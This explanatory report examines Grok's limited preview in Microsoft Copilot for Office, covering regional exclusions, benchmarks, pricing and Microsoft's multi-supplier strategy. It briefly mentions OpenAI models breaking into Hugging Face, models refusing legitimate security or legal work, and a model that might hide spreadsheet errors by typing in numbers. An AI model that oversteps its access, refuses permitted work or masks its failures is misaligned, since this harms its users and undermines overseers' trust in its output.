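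Government customers probably can't use Grok. Microsoft kept Claude out of its US government clouds because Anthropic's models there lacked FedRAMP authorisation, and tenants in those clouds don't see the switch. The same reasoning would apply to Grok, but no account of the preview mentions government clouds.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft's copyright promise covers Grok. Microsoft extended the promise to Claude in Copilot when Anthropic became a subprocessor. Shintaku's summary for Grok mentions the Product Terms, the Data Protection Addendum and enterprise data protection, but not copyright. The promise may well apply, since Microsoft attaches it to Copilot as a product. A publisher or an advertising agency should get written confirmation before it uses Grok to draft text for clients.

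### Why is Europe excluded?

Microsoft doesn't appear to have explained why it left out the EU, EFTA and the UK. Quickenden, who writes for British readers, quoted Microsoft's sentence on the exclusion and concluded only that those readers would have to wait.

Claude's history in Europe helps narrow down the possible reasons. The main obstacle for Claude was the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Microsoft says this goes further than the law requires. When Anthropic became a subprocessor in January, its models were outside the boundary, so Microsoft turned them off by default for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK, and on for most other commercial customers. European administrators could still turn Claude on if they accepted that its processing fell outside the boundary.

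Microsoft is now removing that obstacle. On 5 November, Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced that Claude would process European data inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year (*Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, 2026). His post only announced the move, which has sometimes been described as complete. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) and Topedia Blog both give 9 December as the date of the move. Lamanna's post covers the EU and EFTA and doesn't mention the UK.

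| | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Became a subprocessor | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Default in most other regions | On | Off |
| EU and EFTA, early December 2026 | Off, but administrators can turn it on | Not available |
| UK, early December 2026 | Probably off, but administrators can turn it on | Not available |
| EU Data Boundary | Due to enter on 9 December | No date announced |

So Microsoft has treated Grok more strictly than Claude. There are three plausible explanations, and all of them are inference.

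The first explanation is that SpaceXAI can't yet process data inside the boundary. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain a complete ban, because Anthropic couldn't either for most of 2026 and Microsoft still let Europeans choose Claude. It also doesn't explain the UK, which is outside the boundary.

Another possible explanation is ordinary caution with an early release. Microsoft often starts small, and in February it limited Grok in Copilot Studio to the United States while it evaluated its "readiness" for other regions. But by September, the only exclusion it named was Europe. If Microsoft were just starting small, it would more likely have listed the countries where Grok was available.

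The third is regulation, as European and British authorities were investigating Grok over sexualised images of real people. This explanation best fits the regional restrictions, since it would explain why Microsoft excluded the UK along with the EU and why it barred Grok where it had only turned Claude off. It seems the most likely main reason, perhaps combined with the data problem. But the investigations concerned images, and Grok in Copilot appears to handle only text and edits, so it isn't clear that they would have stopped Microsoft from offering it.

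Claude's entry into the boundary was planned for about eleven months after it became a subprocessor. If the boundary were the only obstacle for Grok, the same interval would suggest a wait until August 2027. This forecast is very weak, because it rests on one case and Microsoft hasn't said it plans to bring Grok into the boundary at all.

### Availability in December 2026

As of early December, Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint still appears to be the limited preview that Microsoft announced in September, with no sign of a general release, a withdrawal, or an expansion to another region or app.

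The best evidence against a general release is Microsoft's Copilot roadmap, as it stood on 3 December. It lists announcements going back to April, including nearly every important new model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, appears on 11 November. Grok doesn't appear anywhere. Microsoft would probably have added an entry if it had opened Grok to all Copilot customers, especially around its Ignite conference in November.

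The roadmap is weaker evidence about smaller changes, because it doesn't list the September preview of Grok either. Microsoft could have added a country or ended the preview without updating the page.

An independent account from mid-November suggests that the preview was still running. buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026) said that a user "in the right tenant" could open a Word document and find Grok in the menu. It described the rollout as starting with Frontier customers and called the choice "an admin decision". The article mainly compares the two models and links to other reports for these facts, so it may not be based on a new test.

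Administrators can check whether Grok is available by looking for SpaceXAI in the list of subprocessors in their admin center. If it is there, they can offer Grok to Frontier users with a Copilot licence. If it isn't, the tenant may be in an excluded region, or the phased rollout may not have reached it yet.

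## How good is Grok at office work?

The current versions of Grok are about as good at long office tasks as the GPT and Claude models of summer 2026. Anthropic's newer models are better, and Copilot users can choose those too. The evidence comes from tests outside Office.

### Which Grok is in Copilot?

Microsoft didn't name the version, but Copilot probably started with Grok 4.6, as Punto Informatico guessed. Musk had just postponed Grok 4.7 because, he said, it still stopped too early on hard tasks.

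SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, nine days after the preview opened. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) lists several places to get the model, including the coding tool Cursor and unnamed "cloud platforms", but not Copilot. Microsoft may have since switched Copilot from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7, which costs the same. Users couldn't tell from the model picker, which shows only the name "Grok".

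SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Grok 4.8 has taken longer. On 10 November, Musk said that it had entered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. He blamed part of the delay on a rewrite of the company's training software, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). In early December, Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) reported a rumoured 9 December launch but no official date, price or test scores.

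Microsoft added several GPT and Claude models to Copilot around the same time. Digital Pakistan reported that Claude Opus 5 arrived in August, and Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) describes the October additions.

| Month in 2026 | New public version of Grok | Some new GPT and Claude models in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| August | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol |
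| October | None | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| November | None | Claude Fable 5.2 |

### How does Grok score on long office tasks?

The most relevant test is probably AA-Briefcase, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Industry experts built it around projects that would take people several weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis (2026) grades whether the work is correct, how good the analysis is and how well the model presents it. The company keeps the test questions private so developers can't train their models on them.

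It reports the results as Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. A grader compares two models' work on the same task and picks the better one, and the scores summarise many such comparisons. Only the gap between two scores has any meaning. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

`1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))`

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. These figures are only a rough guide for AA-Briefcase, because its scores also include marks against a fixed list of criteria.

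Grok 4.6 scored 1577 in August. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed it level with Claude Fable 5 and behind the Claude Opus 5 models. Grok did similarly well on all three parts of the grading. It came second to Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA, which tests tasks from professions such as law, nursing and financial analysis. However, its lead there over Claude Fable 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max was too small to be reliable.

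Grok has improved rapidly, so impressions of it from the spring are out of date. On the company's overall index, which combines nine tests, Grok 4.6 scored 61, compared with 56 for Grok 4.5 and 38 for Grok 4.3, the version from April. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63.

SpaceXAI published these scores with Grok 4.7:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
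|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (long office projects, Elo) | 1546 | 1657 | 1487 | 1678 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (legal work) | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long tasks on a command line) | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |

By the Elo formula, Grok 4.7 should beat GPT-5.6 Sol on about 73% of the office tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on about 47%. The improvement on the two long-task tests suggests that SpaceXAI at least partly fixed the problem Musk had described. But some of the gain may come from running Grok 4.7 at "xHigh" effort and Grok 4.6 only at "High", since a higher setting lets a model work longer before it answers.

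Grok's lead in legal work is large, but a law firm should notice that the best score in that row is below 20%.

GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model by then. SpaceXAI did compare Grok 4.7 with GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, where Grok scored 1695 and Astra 1542. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1735. Astra is one of the strongest models overall, so its lower score is surprising and shows that a model's general ranking can be a poor guide to how well it handles documents.

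Grok's position had weakened by late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) released a harder version of its index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with 1812, 155 points above Grok 4.7's September score. If the two scores are comparable, Grok would win about 29% of the time against Sonnet, but they may not be quite comparable because Elo scores can shift as new models join the test.

Office work makes up only a quarter of the overall index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on it, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. The article doesn't mention Grok, so Grok 4.7 scored 50 or less if the index included it.

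None of these results includes a separate score for spreadsheets. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long PDF documents, even the leading model in October passed every check on only 33% of the tasks.

### Errors, speed and price

A model hallucinates when it makes up an answer instead of responding "I don't know." Artificial Analysis measures hallucination with its AA-Omniscience test, which Claude Opus 5.5 led in October. The company doesn't discuss Grok's hallucination rate in its articles on Grok 4.6 and the October index, so Grok's strong office scores don't show that it rarely makes things up.

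SpaceXAI has also documented its models poorly. According to Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), Grok 4.6 was the company's second release in a row without a model card, the document where developers normally describe a model's tests and known weaknesses.

In *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.6*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one programmer complained that when an approach didn't work, the model immediately tried another without finding out why, and that mistakes then piled up. This is one person's experience with code, but it resembles Musk's complaint about Grok 4.7 before its release. The equivalent in a spreadsheet would be replacing a formula that returns an error with a typed-in number.

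The evidence on efficiency is better. Grok 4.6 finished AA-Briefcase tasks in about 53 turns on average, compared with about 103 for Claude Opus 5, and read about a quarter as much text. A turn is one round in which the model acts and then sees the result. Fewer turns usually mean a shorter wait, but the wait also depends on the computers that run the model. SpaceXAI advertises Grok 4.7 as "twice as fast" as comparable models, but its announcement doesn't say how it measured this.

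Grok is cheap for companies that pay by use. AI companies charge per token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. In August, Grok 4.6 cost $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million tokens of output. Claude Opus 5 cost $5 and $25, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. For a task with 100,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, the cost would be:

- Grok 4.6: $0.20 + $0.03 = $0.23
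- Claude Opus 5: $0.50 + $0.125 = about $0.63
- GPT-5.6 Sol: $0.50 + $0.15 = $0.65

The difference in cost depends on how many tokens each model uses. OpenAI has also become more competitive on price. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 (before rounding) at about an eighth of the cost per task. There's no sign that Copilot users pay less for choosing Grok, since it comes with the ordinary licence.

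### Why might Grok perform differently in Copilot?

Artificial Analysis runs many of its tests in its own software, where a model can open files, run tools and work for dozens of turns. In Office, Microsoft decides what the model receives and what it can do. Grok's strength in long projects with thousands of files may therefore help little when someone asks for a new column in one workbook.

The effort setting could matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the October index at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, at about a tenth of the cost. That gap was larger than most gaps between leading models. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the setting it uses for Grok, but it has good reason to avoid the slowest and most expensive one, because people working in a spreadsheet want quick answers.

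Microsoft has also had much longer to adapt Copilot's instructions and tools to GPT and Claude than to Grok. This probably puts Grok at a disadvantage at first, though good tools could prevent some of its mistakes.

PowerPoint may be a particular weakness. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) that, two days after the preview began, Musk said Grok 4.7's multimodal performance (its handling of images as well as text) still needed fixing. If Copilot sends Grok an image of a slide to check the layout, Grok may miss overlapping text that another model would detect.

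The reports on the preview by Shintaku, Windows Central and Punto Informatico don't directly compare the three model families inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which would settle much of the question of how good Grok is at office work. Windows Central credits Grok with "multi-step logic and mathematical prowess" but gives no test results from Office.

### Is Grok "10 times better"?

There is no good evidence for Musk's claim that his spreadsheets and presentations would be "10 times better" with Grok. He didn't say what he was comparing it with. If he meant the other models in Copilot, a generous reading is that people would prefer Grok's work ten times as often as theirs. That would require a lead of 400 Elo points. On AA-Briefcase, Grok 4.7 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 170 points, which means odds of about 2.7 to one that people would prefer its work. It was slightly behind Claude Fable 5.1.

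Musk's later assessments were far more modest. In the exchange where he mentioned the multimodal problem, he rated Grok 4.7 about level with Claude Opus 5, which was already in Copilot. When someone asked him in November how Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he replied "Not as good", according to Schock.

These tests compare models with one another, so they can't show whether Grok improves on files made without any AI. If that was Musk's claim, he could say much the same of GPT or Claude.

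### How can a firm compare the models itself?

A firm with access to the preview can run a useful trial in a few days. It should start with 40 real tasks that match its staff's usual mix of work, such as 20 in Excel, 12 in Word and eight in PowerPoint. It should leave out confidential files unless it has already decided that SpaceXAI may handle them.

For each task, the firm should write down what a good result looks like before anyone sees the answers. For a sales table, the criteria might be that the totals are right, the formulas are live and no other cells have changed. For a report, a reviewer could check every number against the source and count the unsupported statements.

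One person then runs each task twice, once with Grok and once with GPT or Claude, using the same wording and a fresh copy of the file each time. They should choose the models by name rather than use Auto, and finish within a day or two, because Microsoft may change the model behind a menu entry.

A second person who knows the work well should judge the results without knowing which model produced them. The files should be labelled A and B, with the order shuffled for each task. The judge should see only the finished files, because Copilot displays an indicator when it uses Claude. Knowing the models' names could bias the judge, since many people strongly like or dislike Musk.

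Suppose the judge prefers Grok on 24 tasks and GPT on 16. That is a 60% share and looks like a clear win, but it could easily be luck. If the models were equally good, each task would be like a coin toss. The chance of 24 or more heads in 40 tosses is about 0.134. A lead of that size for GPT would have been just as surprising, so the firm should double the figure:

`p = 2 × 0.134 ≈ 0.27`

Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven in about 27% of such trials. The result is compatible with a true preference for Grok of about 45% to 74%. With 40 tasks, Grok would need to win 27 to 13 for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. A 26 to 14 split gives a p-value of about 0.08.

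The same 60% share would be stronger evidence if it came from more tasks. If the judge preferred Grok on 120 tasks out of 200, p would fall to about 0.006. The tasks should differ from one another, because the firm would learn little more from five versions of the same sales table than from one. The firm should leave ties out of this calculation and report them separately. Many ties would suggest that the choice of model hardly matters for the firm's work.

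The firm should also count serious errors separately, since a judge may prefer an attractive report that contains a wrong total. Forty tasks are too few to show that a model is safe to leave unchecked, because even if Grok made no serious errors in them, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 7%.

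## Why does Microsoft offer models from OpenAI's rivals?

Microsoft began offering other companies' models in Copilot a year before Grok arrived, even though it owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Its executives say customers want the right model for each task, and they also cite cost and the danger of relying on one model. Grok has played a small part so far. Claude and Microsoft's own models have probably replaced GPT for much more work.

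### How Copilot came to have several suppliers

Copilot originally ran on OpenAI's models. When Microsoft added Claude in September 2025, it wrote that Copilot would "continue to be powered by OpenAI's latest models". Customers could use Claude only in Copilot Studio and, through the Frontier program, in Researcher, and an administrator had to allow it first. Grok was added to Office a year later on almost the same terms.

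Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor in January 2026, and Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most business customers outside Europe. In May, Claude became the default model in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word due to follow, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became the "preferred" model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork.

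| Date | Change in Copilot |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude joins Researcher and Copilot Studio, if an administrator allows it |
| January 2026 | Anthropic becomes a subprocessor, and Claude is on by default for most customers outside Europe |
| May 2026 | Claude becomes the default in Excel and PowerPoint |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 becomes the preferred model in the three apps, Chat and Cowork |
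| 12 September 2026 | Grok joins the three apps as a preview, off by default |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol arrive |
| 11 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 arrives |

"Preferred" is a looser term than "default". Quartz reported that Copilot may select GPT-5.6 when it determines that the model fits the task, so some requests presumably still go to other models. IDM noted that, as of July, Microsoft had not said whether it would reverse the Claude defaults from May. Excel users on Auto may therefore still get Claude sometimes. Microsoft doesn't appear to have named a new preferred model since, although OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger ones.

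Microsoft built Cowork in close collaboration with Anthropic. At launch, it used both Claude and the harness from Anthropic's own Cowork product. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. Since July, though, OpenAI's model has had preferred status in Microsoft's product.

Between 27 April and 11 November, Microsoft listed six new Claude models and five new GPT models on its Copilot roadmap, not counting one image model. They arrived on ten separate dates, about one every three weeks. The actual pace was a little faster, because the roadmap omits the two October additions. The roadmap also dates Claude Opus 5 to 24 July, slightly earlier than the August date in Digital Pakistan's report.

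### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft also makes a family of models called MAI, short for Microsoft AI. These models don't appear in the September picture of the model picker, so many people may use one without knowing it.

In April, Microsoft told investors that MAI models were already generating images in Bing and PowerPoint. On the 29 July earnings call, Satya Nadella said the company's MAI-Code-1-Flash model was delivering "comparable quality to GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks" in Excel at a significantly lower cost (Microsoft, 2026). He also said an MAI image model had cut the cost of running AI chips in PowerPoint by up to 84%.

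Microsoft measured these savings itself, and "the most common tasks" excludes the difficult ones. But most spreadsheet requests are probably easy. For example, Microsoft could give the sales manager's growth column to a cheap in-house model without anyone noticing a difference.

Earlier in July, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft was shifting towards its own MAI models in Word and Excel to save money. Within days, GPT-5.6 became the preferred model. Quartz cited an observation from the news site TechCrunch that both could be true, because Microsoft can prefer OpenAI's model while building up its own to control costs.

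In October, Microsoft said its MAI models should approach the abilities of leading models within three to six months of those models' release, at a fraction of the training cost, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Even if Microsoft meets that goal, customers who want the newest abilities would still need a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another company during those months. Microsoft launched more of its own models, led by MAI Code 2, at its Ignite conference in November, Constantin reported.

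### What is the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI?

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Agreements in October 2025 and April 2026 set most of the partnership's current terms.

The first accompanied OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. It gave Microsoft a 27% stake on 28 October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft's AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*. That figure is "as-converted", which means it counts investments that can become ordinary shares as if they already had. Any shares OpenAI has issued since could have reduced the stake. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion in total funding and had paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library.

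OpenAI also committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now ran through 2032 (VectorShift). Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it offer OpenAI computing capacity before OpenAI could go to another cloud company.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again on 27 April 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft, compared the new terms with the old ones. In the table, "AGI" means artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI would match people across most kinds of work.

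| | After October 2025 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive until OpenAI reaches AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Can OpenAI sell its models through other clouds? | Microsoft had exclusive rights | Yes, all its products |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from OpenAI products it resold | No revenue share |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, with an end tied to AGI | Still 20%, through 2030, up to a cap |

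OpenAI wrote in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* that Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and that its new products will ship first on Azure, unless they need capabilities that Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the April deal as a trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and no longer had to share revenue from the OpenAI products it resold.

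Microsoft added Claude to Copilot in September 2025, a month before the first of these agreements, so they don't explain why Copilot has rival models. The agreements do secure Microsoft's supply of GPT until 2032, so it has no urgent need to find a replacement.

The terms also give Microsoft a reason to keep using GPT. Its licence allows it to run OpenAI's models on its own computers, whereas it presumably has to pay Anthropic or SpaceXAI for each request they handle. Grok's low list price may therefore be less of a bargain for Microsoft than for an ordinary customer. Microsoft also benefits when OpenAI does well elsewhere, through its stake and the 20% payments.

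### Better results and lower costs

Microsoft said it added Claude to bring customers "the best AI innovation from across the industry". Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Begins Rolling Out More Model and Agent Options for M365 Copilot*, also cited two explanations from press reports: Microsoft's own tests had found Claude better than GPT, and Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI.

Microsoft's changes of default model support the first explanation. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, told Fortune in March, according to IDM. Claude became the default in two apps in May, and GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in July. A poor default would annoy many paying users, so Microsoft had good reason to choose on quality. But it hasn't released the tests behind either decision, and cost could have influenced both.

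Grok's quality is a plausible reason for Microsoft to run a trial. Grok 4.6 was close to the leading models on long office tasks when the preview opened. Microsoft may also want to see whether it performs as well in Excel, which outside tests can't show.

The evidence on cost is more direct. Most Copilot customers pay a fixed monthly fee, so each request reduces Microsoft's profit. On the July call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that greater use of Copilot had contributed to a slightly lower profit margin in the part of the business that includes Office.

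A rough calculation shows why the choice of model matters. At August list prices, a task with 100,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output cost $0.65 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.23 on Grok 4.6. Suppose an employee runs 40 such tasks a month on a $30 licence:

- GPT-5.6 Sol: 40 × $0.65 = $26.00
- Grok 4.6: 40 × $0.23 = $9.20

Microsoft almost certainly doesn't pay list price, especially for the GPT models it runs itself. But a heavy user could still cost Microsoft a large part of the monthly fee. This also helps explain why it has started charging separately for some long tasks.

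Microsoft seems to address the cost problem mainly by sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. In October, it said that a system called Copilot Fusion could match leading models while costing up to 77% less and running up to 40% faster, according to AlphaSense. Nadella gave slightly different figures when answering questions and supported them with a coding benchmark on which Fusion came second or third. None of these figures measures how much Microsoft saves in Word or Excel.

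Microsoft doesn't seem to have linked Grok to these savings. If it had added Grok mainly to save money, it would have had little reason to leave it off by default and exclude Europe. Cost could become a stronger motive if Grok passes the trial.

### Bargaining power and protection against failures

An analyst's explanation, which Microsoft's executives don't offer in public, is that having several suppliers gives Microsoft bargaining power. A customer that can switch suppliers can more easily refuse a price rise or ask for improvements. Nadella told investors that in Copilot's design "any given model at any given time is swappable".

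The events of May to July fit this explanation. OpenAI lost its preferred position to Claude in two apps, then regained it after working with Microsoft to optimise GPT-5.6 for office work. But GPT-5.6 may simply have been the better model in July, and there is no evidence that Microsoft got a lower price. Grok probably adds less bargaining power than Claude did, since Microsoft already had an alternative to OpenAI.

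OpenAI had its own reasons to loosen its relationship with Microsoft. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that OpenAI "can't afford to be constrained to a single cloud" while Anthropic was selling through several, as quoted by IDM.

Nadella told investors that separating the model from the rest of the system brings "business continuity and resilience because every model is substitutable". CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* quotes him as saying on the same call that "if a given model goes away then you can't be left high and dry". That remark was about cybersecurity, but he said Microsoft was designing for cost and resilience in office work too.

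Nadella's example was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that a company may need other models to repair the damage one model has caused, and that it "can't be subject to the refusals of one model". Refusals matter in security work because a model may decline to analyse malicious code even for someone defending against it. They matter less in Word, although a model could also refuse to help a lawyer summarise evidence in a violent case.

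The release of GPT-5.6 is an example closer to Office. Until that week in July, only a small number of partners vetted by the US government could use the model. According to Quartz, the general release followed an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. A product that depended on one supplier's next model could have been delayed for a long time for reasons its maker couldn't control.

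A choice of models helps only when the problem is with a model. In November, a Microsoft 365 outage took down Outlook and Teams around the world, and a second AI supplier would not have restored either service. Grok is also a poor backup for now, because most customers haven't turned it on and European customers can't.

### Customer demand and platform income

Microsoft's executives often say that customers asked for a choice of models. Spataro told Fortune there was "so much demand" for a platform where people don't feel they have to move on to the next vendor. The figures on this demand come mostly from developers on Azure AI Foundry. In January, Microsoft (2026) said 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models there. By July, the number of customers building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year.

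The growth started from a small base. If the two statements count roughly the same customers, which isn't certain, the total would be about 7,500 (five times 1,500), less than a tenth of Foundry's 100,000 customers in July. Developers also have different needs from people who write reports. These figures don't show that many Office users want to choose a model, or that they asked for Grok. The preview could give Microsoft a first indication of whether Office users want this choice.

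Offering a choice of models may benefit Microsoft most by helping it keep customers. Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats by July. At $18 to $30 per seat a month, those would bring in about $6.5 billion to $10.8 billion a year before discounts. An employee who prefers Claude can use it in Word without a separate subscription, which gives the employer less reason to buy from Anthropic directly. The same applies to employees who prefer Grok, although there are probably fewer of them.

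Microsoft can also earn money from the AI companies. Hood told investors that demand for Azure was growing "no matter what model is chosen". Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity in a partnership with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to a copy of the announcement reposted by invest24. Microsoft also invested in Anthropic and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June 2026, so it profits in several ways when customers choose Claude.

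Azure income is a much weaker motive for offering Grok in Office, because SpaceXAI appears to run the model itself and a request from Word probably earns Azure nothing extra. Microsoft earns the usual Copilot fee and presumably has to pay SpaceXAI out of it.

### Is Microsoft moving away from OpenAI?

Copilot depends less on OpenAI than it did in mid-2025. The change began with Claude, which Microsoft later made the default in two of its most important apps. Grok has contributed very little to the change, because it is a preview that an administrator has to turn on and it isn't the default in any app.

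Default models are the best public evidence of OpenAI's standing in Copilot, because most people never change them. By that measure, OpenAI's position improved in 2026 after weakening. Two months before Grok arrived, GPT-5.6 had become the preferred model in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

Usage by model would be better evidence, but Microsoft doesn't seem to publish it. In October, it said Copilot's daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter, but that figure doesn't show how many requests went to GPT, Claude, Grok or MAI. If Microsoft's own MAI models now handle most of the simple requests, GPT could be losing share even while it is the preferred model. MAI would then be a bigger threat to OpenAI's place in Copilot than Grok is.

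OpenAI supplies models to Copilot and is also one of Azure's largest customers. If Microsoft removed GPT from Copilot, OpenAI would still owe it the same amount for computing. The financial figures therefore show how closely the two companies are tied together, not which model answers a request in Excel.

Those ties have become stronger in terms of revenue:

| Period | Revenue from OpenAI | Microsoft's total revenue | OpenAI's share |
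|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | $331 billion | about 7% |
| Quarter to September 2026 | $10 billion | $92.3 billion | about 11% |

The annual figure, from *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026), includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Prior adds that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June. The quarterly figure is from *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), which points out that OpenAI brought in more than Xbox did. Microsoft opened the Grok preview during that quarter.

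OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue alone is much higher. Corden (2026) reported an estimate of around 70%, based on Microsoft's filings, in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. That looks roughly right. Microsoft's AI business had reached an annual rate of $37 billion by March, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is about 65% of that. The comparison is loose because the $24.1 billion is a year's total, while the $37 billion projects a single quarter over a year.

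Microsoft's contracted revenue, the money customers have agreed to pay for work it hasn't yet delivered, shows how long its relationship with OpenAI is likely to last. OpenAI accounted for 45% of that revenue in January, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of that month's earnings call.

Microsoft didn't give OpenAI's share on the July call, but the figures it did give set a minimum. Total contracted revenue had risen by 84% in a year to $678 billion, while the part from everyone except OpenAI had risen by 25%:

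1. The total a year earlier was $678 billion ÷ 1.84, or about $368 billion.
2. Even if none of that came from OpenAI, the other customers' part would have grown to $368 billion × 1.25, or $460 billion.
3. OpenAI's part in June 2026 was therefore at least $678 billion − $460 billion, or $218 billion.

That is about 32% of the total. The true share was probably higher, because OpenAI already had some contracts with Microsoft a year earlier. Hood said all of the latest quarter's growth came from customers other than the leading AI companies, so the share may have fallen somewhat since January. By October, the total was almost unchanged at $677 billion.

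Microsoft is trying to avoid relying on a single model while it earns more than ever from OpenAI. Grok would be better evidence of a move away from OpenAI if Microsoft turned it on by default or made it the default model in one of the apps. Claude took about four months to go from subprocessor to default model in Excel. At the same pace, Grok would become a default model in January 2027, but Microsoft has given no sign of planning this.

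### What do several suppliers cost customers?

The drawback of this choice for customers is mostly extra work. The most obvious problem is uneven results. Suppose a finance team wrote and carefully tested instructions for its monthly Excel report in June, when Claude was the default. In July, Copilot could have started using GPT-5.6 for the same instructions and produced different formulas or a different layout, although nobody on the team had changed a setting. Choosing a model by name reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

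Support also gets harder. When an employee reports a wrong total, the help desk needs to know which app and model produced it and on what date. The employee may not know, especially if the model picker was set to Auto. The available models can also differ between apps. When Claude was already available in Excel and PowerPoint, Microsoft still listed Word as due in summer 2026.

Offering rivals' models can complicate administrators' work, as the settings for Claude show. In Europe, the general Claude setting is off by default, but a separate setting for Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint is on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026. Microsoft told administrators of older tenants to look up their default in its Message Center, where it posts notices about changes. Two French companies with identical licences could therefore have different models in Excel even if neither has changed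 a setting. If an administrator turns on the general setting for any user, the separate one becomes unavailable.

Administrators also have to keep up with changes. On 1 May, Microsoft ended the older arrangement under which Claude was supplied under Anthropic's own terms. Organisations that hadn't approved Anthropic as a subprocessor by then lost access to Claude and the features that depended on it.

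Contracts are simpler than they were in 2025, when Foley warned customers to read the terms closely before using Claude. But a careful legal team still has to check each supplier for exceptions, data locations and security approvals, and check again when something changes. At least six such changes fell in the 15 months from Claude's arrival to its planned entry into the EU Data Boundary.

A large bank can assign people to this work, but a company with 20 employees probably can't. The smaller company can reduce the work by approving one outside supplier and turning the others off. It would lose some of the protection that Nadella described, but a short outage is usually tolerable for ordinary documents and spreadsheets.

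## How did Grok reach Office, and what does Musk's company gain?

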